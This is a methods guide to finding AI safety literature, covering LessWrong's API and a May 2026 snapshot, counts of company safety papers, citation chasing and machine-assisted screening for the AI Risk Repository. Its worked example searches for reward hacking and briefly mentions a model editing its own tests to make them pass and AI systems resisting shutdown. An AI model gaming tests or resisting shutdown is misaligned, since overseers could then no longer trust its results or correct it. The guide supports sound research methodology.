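A request for a list can return at most 100 items, and LessWrong's overview doesn't describe a way to request the next 100. A search that returns exactly 100 posts has probably left some out, and because the ranking rule is unclear, there is no way to tell which. It is best to split a broad search into narrower ones that each return fewer than 100. Requesting `/api/search` without a search term returns instructions for that route, which are worth saving with the results in case the instructions change.

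The option `compact=1` shortens the output for single posts by leaving out some images, mathematics and tables. A reviewer who plans to search the text should leave it off.

### A public copy from May 2026

A published copy of LessWrong contains 45,933 posts and 906,338 comments. A Python script collected them through GraphQL between 6 and 9 May 2026. It requested only what an anonymous visitor can see and kept everything it received, including posts with negative scores.

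The copy gives each post's ID, title, author, date, karma, full text and any outside link. Link posts make up 12% of the posts (5,516), and some may have little text of their own. No author is listed for 1,510 posts (3.3%), so a search by author would miss them. "Frontpage" posts, which LessWrong shows on its front page by default, make up 49%. Most of the rest are "personal" posts, which can be on any subject. A reviewer who browses the live site should therefore set the filter on the all-posts page to include both kinds.

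The script skipped drafts, unlisted posts and posts awaiting approval. It also skipped short-form posts, now called quick takes, which are a bigger loss for a literature search. Each user's quick takes are technically comments on a single page, so by skipping these pages the script presumably lost the comments too. Another collection, described in *I built a semantic search engine for LessWrong*, included 6,329 quick takes with karma of 5 or more, not counting replies. Researchers sometimes post early results or half-formed ideas as quick takes, and these can disprove a claim that nobody has thought of X.

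The copy also has no field for tags or for whether a post is on the Alignment Forum. To search only the Alignment Forum, a reviewer has to get a list of its post IDs from another source and match it against the copy.

Even so, a snapshot like this has a big advantage over the live site, because two people who search the same file for "reward hacking" get the same posts. Results on the live site can change when posts are edited or withdrawn. Votes can change them too, since a search limited to posts with at least 25 karma gains and loses items as karma changes, and one vote can remove a tag. The team may also replace the search software, as the EA Forum did.

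Posts may be added to a date range after a reviewer has searched it. The earliest post in the copy is dated 2005, four years before LessWrong opened, so at least some posts seem to have kept their dates from an earlier site. If the team imports more old posts, they will turn up in searches of years that the reviewer thought were finished.

The snapshot records each post as it stood in May 2026, so a search for posts from 2020 will also match words added in 2024 and will miss posts withdrawn in 2023. Its latest post is from 6 May 2026. A sensible compromise is to search the snapshot for posts up to that date, then use GraphQL for later ones and save the results.

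### A worked example: reward hacking in 2025

Suppose a reviewer wants every Alignment Forum post from 2025 on reward hacking. Before searching, the reviewer has to decide whether quick takes and comments count, and in this example they don't. The reviewer also notes the date of the search, because it covers only the posts that were on the Alignment Forum that day.

To search by tag, the reviewer looks for tags on reward hacking and related ideas, such as specification gaming and Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to stop working once people aim for it). For each tag, they list the posts and keep those from 2025 that are also on the Alignment Forum. On LessWrong, these posts show a second karma score next to the Omega symbol. The search takes perhaps an hour. It will miss posts that nobody tagged, posts whose tag other users voted away, and posts where reward hacking is one section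 of a longer argument.

**By keyword.** Next come separate searches for "reward hacking", "specification gaming", "reward gaming", "reward tampering" and "wireheading", with the reviewer saving each set of results. Any search that reaches 100 results needs splitting, for example by adding a second word. Keywords will find many of the untagged posts. They will miss a post that describes a model editing its own tests to make them pass and never gives the behaviour a name. (Searching by meaning instead of words, as *Semantic search over every LessWrong post* does, may help with these.)

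Finally, the reviewer downloads every post from 2025 through GraphQL, one month at a time. The periods should overlap by a day so that no post is missed, and the reviewer removes duplicates by matching post IDs. The interactive GraphQL page shows which field marks Alignment Forum posts. After filtering on that field, the reviewer reads every title and opening paragraph and searches the full texts for the keywords.

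Screening every Alignment Forum post from one year should take a day or two. By the time of its 2021 FAQ, the forum had about 2,000 posts after nearly three years, or roughly 700 a year. At 30 seconds each, 700 posts take about six hours. If 2025 had twice as many, screening them would take two days. Screening all of LessWrong would take much longer, so the reviewer would have to narrow the list by keyword first.

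The full listing will still miss posts that their authors withdrew before the download or that members promoted to the Alignment Forum after it. The reviewer will also overlook some relevant posts whose titles and openings don't indicate the topic, so the full-text search is worth adding.

Comparing the three sets of results can then reveal errors. Every 2025 Alignment Forum post found by tag or keyword should also be in the full listing. If one is missing, the download went wrong, most likely because a limit cut off the end of a month.

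The comparison also shows how well the quicker routes worked. Suppose the three routes together find 60 relevant posts, and the tags find 25 of them and the keywords 40, with 20 in both. The tags then have a relative recall of 25/60, or 42%, and the keywords 40/60, or 67%. Using both finds 45 of the 60, or 75%, and the other 15 appear only in the full listing. A reviewer who wants a few good posts to start from can stop after the tags. One who plans to write that nobody on the Alignment Forum discussed some aspect of reward hacking in 2025 needs the full listing, and should also run the keywords over the rest of LessWrong.

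## Finding company research: two counts of papers from AI companies

A program can retrieve a nearly complete list of LessWrong posts, but AI companies offer no equivalent for their research. A reviewer who wants everything Google DeepMind has published on safety has to compile the list from several places. Two teams that tried this have published enough about their methods and mistakes to show where searches miss company papers.

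### The first count: 61 papers, then 80

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) carried out the first count for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Their report, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, covers papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes only research on "safe AI development", meaning developing systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. They sorted the papers by approach and looked for approaches that the companies were neglecting.

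They went through the companies' websites by hand and collected the papers linked there. They also searched arXiv titles for certain keywords and kept the papers whose first author worked at one of the companies. They had to check the authors' employers separately because arXiv has no search field for employer.

Searching company websites finds papers with unusual titles, as long as the company links to them. Searching arXiv by title keyword can also find papers the company never linked to. Both searches miss a paper if the company didn't link to it and its title contains none of the keywords.

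The first version of the study reported 61 papers. After the team fixed an error in its code, the count rose to 80. If all of the original papers stayed in, the first version had missed 24% of the corrected total, and a reader could not have known this from the count alone.

The first version sorted its papers into eight approaches and listed three more that had no company papers. The corrected version has nine approaches with papers and two without, so the error seems to have made one approach look empty when it wasn't.

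Both versions reach the same main conclusion, that three approaches have few or no papers from the companies and little prospect of more: multi-agent safety (risks that arise when several AI systems interact), safety by design, and model organisms of misalignment (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study the problem).

A stored copy of the institute's page still gives the old count of 61. The corrected page lists 19 interpretability papers in a heading, but the text below credits Anthropic with 12 of 17, presumably because someone updated only one of the numbers. Anyone who cites a count like this should say which version it comes from.

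A reviewer can catch many code errors with little effort by picking ten papers that clearly satisfy the search rules and checking that all ten are in the final output. If one is missing, the program has a fault, because the paper satisfies the rules.

### The missing interpretability papers

The team put its data online, and Arthur Conmy, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, commented on it in the LessWrong discussion *IAPS Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. He wrote that the data missed about half of DeepMind's output on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. When Delaney asked for examples, Conmy listed three papers, two Alignment Forum posts, and two more papers that he would count only under a broad definition.

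The titles of the first three papers help to explain the problem:

- *The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations*
- *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*
- *Jumping Ahead: Improving Reconstruction Fidelity with JumpReLU Sparse Autoencoders*

None of these titles contains "safety", "alignment" or "interpretability". A reviewer searching by title would have to know that sparse autoencoders are used to split a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret to find the last two. They would find the first only by chance or by searching for "language model", which would return thousands of other papers.

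Delaney replied that most of the items matched neither route and agreed that this was a limitation of the method. But the team wouldn't add them, because doing so would be "somewhat ad hoc, and inconsistent between the companies".

This is a reasonable position for a study that compares companies. If the team had added Conmy's papers, DeepMind's total would have risen only because one of its employees happened to read the study, while missing papers from Anthropic and OpenAI would have remained uncounted.

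However, using the same rules for every company doesn't mean finding the same share of each company's papers. If Anthropic links to nearly all its research and DeepMind doesn't, a search that relies on links will favour Anthropic. The study suggests that the focus on interpretability may be peculiar to Anthropic's values and history, citing Anthropic's 12 of the 17 papers (71%). If none of Conmy's items was already among the 17, adding his first three papers would lower Anthropic's share to 60%, and adding all seven items would lower it to 50%. If the five papers that weren't Anthropic's were all DeepMind's, the seven additions would give each company 12.

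The argument for consistency is also much weaker when a study reports gaps. To know whether a company has published anything on a topic, readers need every paper the reviewer can find, however it was found. Listing late additions separately and leaving them out of the totals would have kept the comparison consistent while still showing readers those papers.

Better still, the reviewer can ask someone at every company to name relevant papers. Suppose a search finds 45 papers from company A and 30 from company B. The reviewer then asks one researcher at each company for ten of its relevant papers, and finds that the search had caught nine of A's and six of B's. Dividing the counts by these rates gives about 50 papers for each company. Ten papers are too few for a precise correction, but they would show that the original comparison was unreliable.

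### What counts as a paper

Conmy and Delaney also disagreed about the two Alignment Forum posts on Conmy's list. The study had counted Anthropic's "Circuits Updates", collections of short research notes from its interpretability team, and Conmy thought his own team's posts were of a comparable standard. Delaney answered that Anthropic's website linked to the updates as a "paper". Even if DeepMind used that word more strictly, he preferred to let each company decide what counted.

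Deferring to the company spares the reviewer many awkward judgements, and another person can apply the rule and get the same answer. But it lets a company raise its count by relabelling its web pages. It also undermines the consistency the team wanted to protect, since the study could treat two similar pieces of work differently because of where and how they were published.

A reviewer could instead count only work on arXiv or at a conference. That would treat the updates and the forum posts alike by excluding both, but it would miss some research that exists nowhere else. The fairest approach for the companies is to judge each item by its content, for example by whether it reports a new result and describes enough of the method to assess it. This is slow, and two reviewers will sometimes disagree.

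For most purposes it is best to collect everything, record each item's type, and give the totals with and without informal work. Readers can then see whether a company's lead depends on counting that work. A reviewer looking for gaps should always include the notes and posts, for the same reason they should include quick takes on LessWrong.

### The second count: OpenAlex and the missing Anthropic papers

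Searching by hand was practical for the first count because it covered only three companies and two and a half years. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare five companies with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. They started from OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works that users can search by institution.

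They searched the index for works by authors at each institution whose title or abstract contained one of a set of terms for generative AI, including "language model", "GPT" and "transformer". They identified each institution by its ROR ID, a standard identifier for research organisations. This avoids problems with variant names, but it depends on the index having linked each paper to the right institution.

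This failed completely for Anthropic. According to a footnote, OpenAlex contained no papers from the company, though the wording in the appendix is milder: publications from OpenAI and Anthropic "can sometimes be sparse". Strauss and colleagues explain that OpenAlex leaves out papers published on company websites but includes most arXiv papers.

That explanation must be incomplete, because Anthropic has put many papers on arXiv. Strauss and colleagues cite several of them, including *Constitutional AI*. Most likely, OpenAlex had records for at least some of these papers but didn't link them to Anthropic. A search by institution would then return nothing, even though a search for the title would find the paper.

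A reviewer using OpenAlex now should test it again, since the footnote describes the index as it was in early 2025 and it may have added papers and affiliations since. The reviewer can take 20 papers from a company's own site, including some from the past few months, and look up each title. If the records exist but don't name the company, the reviewer can search by author or topic. If the records don't exist, the reviewer will need to search the company's site or arXiv instead. Each company needs its own test, because OpenAlex may cover Microsoft well and Anthropic poorly.

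Strauss and colleagues filled the gap by using a program to collect pages from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites. They also reused the Anthropic and OpenAI parts of the IAPS data, but not the DeepMind part. They did not collect pages from Meta's site, and they acknowledge that this probably understates the impact of company research. They counted 64 generative AI papers from Meta, the same as from OpenAI, against 369 from Microsoft and 969 from Google DeepMind. Meta's count is probably so low mainly because the search missed papers.

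Strauss and colleagues also counted research blog posts scraped from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, except those that only repeated a paper. Blog posts from the other three companies could not enter the count this way. They applied the search terms only to the OpenAlex papers and automatically counted everything classed as research on the two scraped sites as generative AI. These choices favour Anthropic and OpenAI, although the missing affiliations work against them, and it's hard to say which effect is larger.

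Missing a single paper can greatly change a citation count. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data seemed to lack OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which described the method behind early ChatGPT-style assistants and had about 13,000 citations. The data did contain *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the title of OpenAI's web announcement of the same work, but with no citations attached. Including the first paper's citations would have raised their OpenAI total of 17,709 by about 73%.

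The different titles probably contributed, because the team removed duplicates and looked up citation counts by title. This problem is especially likely with company work, since a company often gives its announcement a friendlier title than the paper. Following the link from the announcement to the paper is safer than matching titles.

Strauss and colleagues say that the shift in emphasis they found broadly confirms the earlier IAPS findings. The two studies share data for two of the companies, so this support is weaker than it sounds. If both the IAPS team and the later scrape missed an OpenAI paper, the studies would agree even though both were wrong.

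The totals themselves shouldn't be compared at all:

| | IAPS | Strauss and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | The same three, Meta and Microsoft |
| **Period** | January 2022 to July 2024 | January 2020 to March 2025 |
| **Sources** | Company websites; arXiv titles | OpenAlex; Anthropic and OpenAI websites; part of the IAPS data |
| **Topic** | Technical work on large-scale misuse and accidents | Technical and policy work on safety and reliability, before and after release |
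| **Informal work** | Included if the company calls it a paper | Research posts included for Anthropic and OpenAI; system cards excluded |
| **Safety papers from companies** | 80 | 383, or 255 after dividing credit among institutions |

### Deciding whose paper it is

The last figure in the table is lower because Strauss and colleagues gave each institution credit in proportion to its share of the authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper. In the arXiv route of the IAPS study, a company got the whole paper if its employee was first author and nothing otherwise.

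Counting every paper a company appears on, rather than only those it led, can more than double its total. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify papers accepted at three large machine learning conferences since 2019. Google DeepMind led 42 of the safety papers and appeared on 107. OpenAI appeared on 74 and Anthropic on 51. The project estimates that it missed about 10% of organisational affiliations, and it doesn't cover reports or blog posts, so even the larger numbers understate the companies' total output.

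First authorship is a fair guide to which projects a company ran itself. To find out what a company's researchers know about a topic, the reviewer should instead include every paper with at least one author from the company. Stein-Perlman's hand-made *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* would be a poor source for this because it mostly ignores collaborations.

Printed affiliations can also mislead. *What holds AI safety together*, a study of who writes papers with whom, notes in its discussion that people on research fellowships may list their graduate programme instead of the fellowship. Work that a company employee supervised could then look purely academic.

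What counts as part of a company also changes. Google merged two of its research groups to form Google DeepMind in 2023. According to Conmy, the IAPS team didn't count work that Google's other researchers did before the merger. Strauss and colleagues combined everything from "Google" and "DeepMind", which helps explain their very large total. A reviewer should decide before searching whether to count work from a company's parent, its subsidiaries and the groups it later absorbed.

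Filtering by affiliation is a bad way to find papers on a topic, whichever rule the reviewer chooses. A reader of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an earlier collection of safety papers, noticed that it included one robustness paper by Hendrycks and colleagues but omitted another from the same year with four times as many citations. The main difference he could see was that the included paper had co-authors at DeepMind.

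### Listing a company's publications

Most companies have a research index, a page that lists their papers and posts, which is the natural place to begin. Some indexes load only the newest items until the visitor scrolls down or presses a button, so the reviewer should check that the list reaches back to the start of the period. Filters such as "safety" or "alignment" depend on the company's judgement of what belongs there, so it's better to copy the whole list and decide afterwards which items to count.

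The index may not include work on the company's other sites. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread and alignment blog need their own searches, and DeepMind researchers use the Alignment Forum, as the posts Conmy listed show. Companies open and abandon sites without much notice, so a list of sites goes out of date. A quick way to update the list is to open the company's ten latest safety papers and note where each one appears. The reviewer should then do the same with older papers, in case the company has stopped using a site that still holds relevant work.

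A reviewer can next check the sitemap, a file in which a website lists its pages for search engines. Another file, `robots.txt`, often gives its location. A sitemap can reveal pages that the index doesn't link to, and a reviewer can filter it for addresses containing "research" or "publications". But the site's owner chooses what goes into it, and it may omit PDFs. Any dates in it usually show when a page last changed, so a redesign can make a paper from 2022 look new. The reviewer therefore has to get the publication date from the page itself.

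Some sites also have a feed, a file that lists new items for subscribers. Feeds usually hold only recent items, so they are nearly useless for searching past years. But a reviewer who subscribes on the day of the main search can use them to catch papers that appear during screening.

System cards need a separate search, because companies may publish them with their product announcements instead of their research. A search for gaps should include them, since a company may describe a safety test only in the card for the model it tested. Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, which makes sense for a count of papers because a card with dozens of tests would still count as one item. The reviewer should search the full text of each card for the topic. Some cards, including the one for OpenAI's o1 model, are also on arXiv, so the reviewer should check for duplicates.

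None of these lists will include a page the company has deleted. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages, may have an older version of the research index, and comparing it with the current one reveals items that have since been removed. The archive can also list the addresses it has stored from one part of a site. Like the crawled forum pages, its copies may lack anything that JavaScript loads, so an old index with no papers on it doesn't mean the company had published none.

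The reviewer should then take the names of company authors from the items already found and search for them on arXiv and the Alignment Forum. This can turn up papers that the company never linked to and that keyword searches would miss, and it would probably have found some of the papers on Conmy's list. Researchers change jobs, so the reviewer has to check where each author worked when the paper came out, preferably on the paper's first page.

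Partner organisations' paper lists can supply some of the missing collaborations. A commenter on *What holds AI safety together* pointed out that several research organisations keep up-to-date lists of the papers they contributed to, and guessed that these would supply 400 to 500 papers. If a company often works with a fellowship programme, the programme's list may be more complete than the company's.

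When merging these lists, the reviewer should note which routes found each item, so that the routes can be compared as in the reward hacking example. If the search for names adds nothing, the list is probably nearly complete, but the names came from the company's own sites, so the search will tend to miss teams that those sites leave out.

Even a perfect list covers only what the company has made public. IAPS notes that companies may have good reasons to withhold some research, such as to avoid helping attackers. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's paper count fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and mention reports that the company may be holding work back for competitive reasons. Gaps in OpenAlex, their only source for DeepMind papers, could also have contributed to the fall. A reviewer who finds no published work from a company on a topic can report that, but can't conclude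 that the company isn't working on it.

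## Citation chasing and expert advice: the AI Risk Repository

Citation chasing needs only a relevant paper to start from, not the right keywords or company names. The reviewer looks at the works that paper cites (backward chasing) and the later works that cite it (forward chasing). Researchers often cite each other even when they use different terms, so this can find papers that a keyword search misses. *Guidelines for Snowballing in Systematic Literature Studies* (Wohlin, 2014) describes a database search on software teams spread over several countries. The search missed a paper that used the term "cross-continent" development, which was found by following citations.

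### Snowballing in rounds

Software engineers call the method snowballing, because each paper they find can lead to more. Wohlin begins with a start set, which is a seed set that the reviewer has already read and decided to include. It should cover different authors, years and publishers, and every research community that may have written on the topic. He gives no fixed size, but a broad topic needs more papers than a narrow one. A round then goes like this:

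1. For each paper in the set, go through its reference list and cross out works that fail basic criteria, such as language or year, and works already examined.
2. Judge the rest by title, authors and place of publication. If that doesn't settle it, look at the passage where the paper cites the work.
3. Open the works that still look promising. Read the abstract first, then as much of the text as the decision needs.
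4. List the later works that cite each paper, using Google Scholar, and judge them in the same way.
5. Put the newly included papers aside as the starting point for the next round.

The reviewer stops when a round adds no new papers. Wohlin then recommends writing to the included papers' authors, especially the most active ones, to ask what is missing. If they suggest something relevant, the rounds start again.

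He tested the procedure on a question about how to predict the effort a software project will take. Two other teams had already answered it with database searches.

| Step | Candidates examined | Papers included |
|---|---|---|
| Start set | 13 | 3 |
| Round 1 | 25 | 7 |
| Round 2 | 223 | 1 |
| Round 3 | 33 | 0 |

The citation chase found the same papers as the earlier teams. Round 2 took most of the work but produced only one paper, which the earlier teams had already noted shouldn't have been in their reviews. Reviewers hope to see this sharp fall in the number of new papers after round 1. If the number doesn't fall, Wohlin suggests a new search with synonyms, because the chase may have missed a whole group of papers.

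Titles alone would have been a poor guide. Wohlin reports that strict screening by title would have lost five of the 11 papers.

This was an easy test, though. Wohlin had read the original study and remembered roughly how many papers to expect. The topic was also much smaller and more tightly connected than AI safety, so starting from any one of the 11 papers would have led to the other ten.

The choice of seeds should matter more in a field like that. Felizardo, Souza and colleagues, in *Assessing diversity in creating seed set for snowballing search*, repeated two software engineering reviews with seeds chosen to vary in author, year and venue. They report that relative recall rose from 92% to 97% and precision from 0.6% to 1.9%. The precision figures are hard to reconcile with their account of the original reviews, which included 35 papers from 1,457 candidates and 43 from 1,942, both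 over 2%. Two reviews are also too few to settle whether varied seeds help, but choosing them takes little effort, so they are still worth using.

### The TARCiS statement

Medical reviewers have more formal guidance. Hirt, Nordhausen and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance on terminology, application, and reporting of citation searching*, present the TARCiS statement, ten recommendations that 27 specialists agreed on over several rounds of questionnaires. They prefer the term "citation searching" because people use "snowballing" to mean either the whole method or only one direction of it.

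The statement recommends that reviewers seriously consider chasing citations in both directions when a topic is hard to search for. Hirt and colleagues list the usual causes as unclear concepts, inconsistent terminology, and vocabulary that overlaps with unrelated subjects. AI safety has all these problems. For an easy topic with a sensitive search string, they suggest checking only the reference lists of the included papers. If those lists contain relevant papers that the string missed, the string wasn't sensitive enough.

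Most of the other advice is practical. Reviewers should use every included paper as a seed and, if they can, search two citation indexes, which record which works cite which. They should remove duplicates before screening and consider another round if the last one found something new. The write-up should report the seeds, the search direction, the indexes, the dates and the number of rounds.

Wohlin thinks snowballing may be a good alternative to database searching as the first step. Hirt and colleagues say that nobody aiming for complete recall should rely on citation searching alone, because researchers who tried to reproduce published reviews that way usually missed papers. The stricter advice is safer for a reviewer who plans to report a gap in AI safety research. Citation searching also needs seed papers, and a topic with no known papers has none, so the reviewer has to start from neighbouring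 topics and hope that any existing work cites them.

The yield of citation chasing varies a lot. Hirt and colleagues describe one review of complex evidence in which backward chasing found 44% of the included studies, forward chasing 7% and the initial keyword searches 25%. In their own review of research on citation searching, backward chasing found 28%, forward chasing 12% and the initial keyword searches 52%.

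### How the Repository found its documents

The AI Risk Repository used all of these routes. Slattery and colleagues were looking for documents that propose a classification of AI risks, and they started with the database search whose string is translated for arXiv above.

| Route | Records or suggestions | Documents included |
|---|---|---|
| Database search, April 2024 | 13,171 | 21 |
| Citation chasing | 4,192, together with the first round of expert advice | 13 |
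| First round of expert advice | (in the figure above) | 9 |
| Suggestions, May 2024 to March 2025 | 44 | 22 |
| Suggestions, March to December 2025 | 78 | 9 |

The first three routes produced 17,288 unique records. (The two figures in the table add up to 75 more, presumably because of duplicates.) The team screened 7,945 of the records, read 91 documents in full and included 43. The database search supplied 21 of the 43, so the review would have included fewer than half as many documents without the other two routes.

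Screening the records from citation chasing and expert advice was about as productive as screening the database results. The stopping rule left 9,343 records unread. If these all came from the databases, as the methods imply, the team screened about 3,800 database records and found 21 documents, or one in roughly 180. Citation chasing and expert advice together yielded 22 documents from 4,192 records, or one in 190.

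The totals don't show why the search missed those 22 documents. Some may not have been in Scopus or the preprint servers. Others may have been there but not matched the search string, or may have been among the records that the string returned but nobody read. A reviewer can tell these cases apart by looking up each late find in the original download, and then in the databases searched. The remedy depends on the cause, because a better string won't help with a document the search had already returned.

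Slattery and colleagues chased citations through Scopus, Google Scholar and preprint servers, which fits the advice to use more than one index. They started from the articles included from the first stage and do not describe a second round starting from the newly found documents. The 21 seed articles led to 13 new documents, which is a high yield. The search was not finished by Wohlin's standard, and another round would probably have found more.

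### Screening with ASReview

The team screened the database results with ASReview, a free program that uses a reviewer's decisions to choose which records to show next. *TiAb Review Plugin* describes ASReview's default method and also uses it in a browser tool. The reviewer first labels a few records as relevant or irrelevant. The program learns from these labels to estimate how likely each remaining record is to be relevant, and shows the most likely ones first. It retrains and reorders the list after every new decision. Relevant records therefore tend to come early, and the reviewer can stop before the end.

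The hard part is knowing when to stop. Slattery and colleagues followed the four conditions that Boetje and van de Schoot (2024), in *The SAFE procedure*, propose. The reviewer keeps going until all of them hold:

1. The reviewer has marked every key paper as relevant. (Key papers are a few that the reviewer already knows should be in the review.)
2. The number of records screened is at least twice the estimated number of relevant records.
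3. The reviewer has screened more than 10% of all the records.
4. The last 50 records were all irrelevant.

The estimate in the second condition comes from a random sample that the reviewers label at the start. Each of the Repository's two screeners labelled 1% of the records, or 132. If two of the 132 had been relevant, the estimate for the full set would have been about 200 relevant records, and the second condition would have required 400 records.

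But the third condition already required more than 1,300. The second condition requires more than the third only if over 5% of the records are relevant, and in the Repository the share was almost certainly below 1%. So only three of the conditions had any effect, and two of those weren't enough.

At one point, the screeners had read plenty of records, the last 50 of them irrelevant, and had found three of their four key papers. The program had ranked the fourth several thousand records further down. A reviewer without a list of key papers would have stopped there and missed it.

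Slattery and colleagues attribute this to a bug in the model but give no details. They may well be right, but the method can also fail this way when it works as intended. The first model, ASReview's default at the time, represented each record by its words, giving more weight to words that are frequent in that record and rare in the others. Such a model can give a relevant paper with unusual wording a low rank, so 50 irrelevant records can appear in a row while relevant papers remain unscreened.

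Boetje and van de Schoot recommend switching to a different model for this reason. The Repository's second model was a neural network trained on the decisions already made. Its inputs were embeddings, which are lists of numbers designed to be similar for texts with similar meanings. The two screeners worked separately, and each found the missing paper within the first two records the new model showed. They continued until they had seen 50 irrelevant records in a row.

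They didn't use the second model from the start because, as Boetje and van de Schoot explain, neural networks need more training data and tend to do badly on the first few records. Screening with the simple model first produces the labels that the complex one needs.

In the last phase, the screeners looked for human mistakes. They trained ASReview's default model again, on the ten highest- and ten lowest-ranked records from the previous phase, and used it to reorder the records they had rejected. They then reread these from the top until they again reached 50 irrelevant records in a row.

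Slattery and colleagues say the four conditions aim at 95% sensitivity, but they didn't measure it. Boetje and van de Schoot call their numbers examples and tell reviewers to choose values that suit the review. A reviewer who wants to report a gap could reasonably ask for 200 irrelevant records in a row instead of 50, and should certainly keep the key papers. *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening* (2026), a test on literature about dementia care, describes the procedure's stopping rule as a minimum share of records plus a run of irrelevant ones. The Repository's screeners had met both conditions before the missing paper appeared.

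*TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) offers a statistical alternative by Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, which tests whether screening has reached a chosen recall, such as 99%, with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. This is more rigorous than counting to 50, but it can take a lot of reading when relevant papers are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than five relevant documents remained among the Repository's 9,343 unread records, a reviewer would have to read a random 45% of them, over 4,000 records, and find none that were relevant.

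### Asking people

In the first round of expert advice, Slattery and colleagues sent their preliminary list of documents to the people who wrote them and to other experts, and asked what was missing. Sending the list is a good idea because most people find it easier to spot what is missing than to produce a list from memory. The round yielded nine documents.

The team has continued to ask for suggestions, and twice a year it screens those it receives from authors, other experts and a public form on its website. By December 2025 people had suggested 122 more documents, and the team had included 31 of them, which brought the total to 74. Counting the first round, 40 of the 74 (54%) came from recommendations.

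Many of the later documents may not have existed in April 2024, so this figure doesn't necessarily mean that month's search failed. It does show how suggestions can keep a review up to date without a repeat search, though nobody knows what share of new documents they catch. The acceptance rate also fell, from half of the first 44 suggestions to nine of the next 78, perhaps because the best-known documents were already included or because the public form attracted less relevant suggestions.

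Expert advice is hard to replace for very recent or oddly worded work, because an expert can recommend a paper that nobody has cited and no search string matches. But experts know their colleagues' work best, and the specialists who helped Boetje and van de Schoot develop their procedure worried that an expert asked for key papers would name those of colleagues. They therefore advised using key papers to check the model but not to train it.

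The same bias affects claims that nobody has worked on a topic. Ten alignment researchers who all read the same forum may agree that a topic is untouched even though control engineers have studied it for years. It's better to ask two people in each of five communities than ten people in one, and to ask them directly, "Do you know of anyone who has tried this?"

### A search of peer-reviewed work: "AI Safety for Everyone"

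Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, used snowballing to make up for searching a narrower set of sources. They wanted to know what risks and remedies the peer-reviewed literature covers, so they searched Web of Science and Scopus, finishing on 1 November 2023. Their query required a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word related to a stage in a system's life, such as "design", "train" or "deploy". To include important work that wasn't peer-reviewed, they also snowballed from 11 papers they considered highly influential.

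After removing duplicates, the AI Risk Repository had 2,666 papers from databases and 117 from snowballing, and it kept 383 in all. Eleven influential papers would normally lead to thousands of citing works, so the snowballing presumably followed only some of the links. The AI Risk Repository describes its approach as not comprehensive and lists the exclusion of preprint servers, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as limitations.

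Of the 74 documents in the AI Risk Repository, 26 are preprints and 15 are reports, so a search limited to journals and conferences would have missed up to 55% of them. The proportion will differ for other topics, and is probably higher for topics that people discuss mainly on forums.

The limitation doesn't undermine Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's argument that AI safety includes a large amount of practical work on current systems, beyond the concern with existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). They found hundreds of papers, which support that argument regardless of what the search missed. The limitation matters more for claims about proportions. The largest group in their collection deals with noise and outliers in data, as one would expect from a query containing "robust". A search of the Alignment Forum for the same years would have produced a very different ranking.

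### Where the links run out

The 11 seeds also illustrate a wider problem, which is that citation chasing can find a document only if a citation connects it to another document and an index has recorded that citation. Much AI safety writing either lacks such citations or has citations that no index has recorded.

Forum posts usually cite other work by linking to it in the text, and the big citation indexes don't treat these links as a reference list. When an arXiv paper cites a post, the post may appear in the paper's printed references but be missing from the index. Hirt and colleagues warn that websites and other informal sources may be found only by checking reference lists, or only in some indexes. So in this field it's worth checking the reference lists of included papers manually, even though using an index is faster.

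Backlinks, which are links from later pages to an earlier one, can substitute for forward chasing. LessWrong lists them below a post under "Mentioned in". A saved copy of the forum allows a more thorough search if it keeps link addresses. Searching its text for a post's ID finds every post or comment in the copy that links to that post, from either forum.

The same method connects the forums with arXiv. Searching the saved copy for a paper's arXiv identifier brings up the posts that discuss it, and some of these will mention related work that the paper doesn't cite. To find papers that cite a post, a reviewer can search for its title in Google Scholar, which sometimes has entries for works it has found only in other works' references. Such an entry links to the papers that cite the post. For a company blog post, the reviewer can search the web for its exact title or address.

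Backlinks are less reliable than references. Authors link to posts for many reasons, and they often discuss a familiar idea without linking to its source, so a post with no backlinks may still have influenced many people.

Backward chasing can't find a paper that came out last week, because nobody has cited it yet. Forward chasing can, if the paper cites one of the seeds and the index has processed its references. Dates were a problem even in Wohlin's small test, where the three seeds came from the last two years of the period he was studying and forward chasing from them found nothing new.

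This matters because most writing in the field is recent, and all but five of the Repository's 74 documents appeared after 2020. A reviewer should include some older seeds that newer authors are likely to cite, and repeat the forward chase just before finishing. It may also help to look for papers that share references with a seed without citing it, which Hirt and colleagues call co-citing references. These papers can be brand new, but Hirt and colleagues say the method needs more research before they can recommend it, and it can return a very long list.

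Some groups don't cite each other at all. An engineer who studies safe control of robots and a forum author who writes about AI systems resisting shutdown may be working on related problems without sharing any references. A citation search that starts with one of them will keep returning work by that person's colleagues. The search will seem to be finishing, because each round returns more papers that the reviewer has already seen, but Wohlin notes that this can mean either that the search has covered most of the area or that it is stuck in one cluster.

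He suggests drawing up a table of which included papers cite which. Many empty cells suggest that other papers may be missing, although the table can't reveal a group of papers that the search missed entirely. A more direct test is to set aside one known paper from each community and chase citations from the rest. If the chase never reaches the robotics paper, for example, it would also have missed the papers linked to it by citation, and the reviewer needs a separate set of seeds for robotics.

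## Collecting everything and then filtering: three maps of the field

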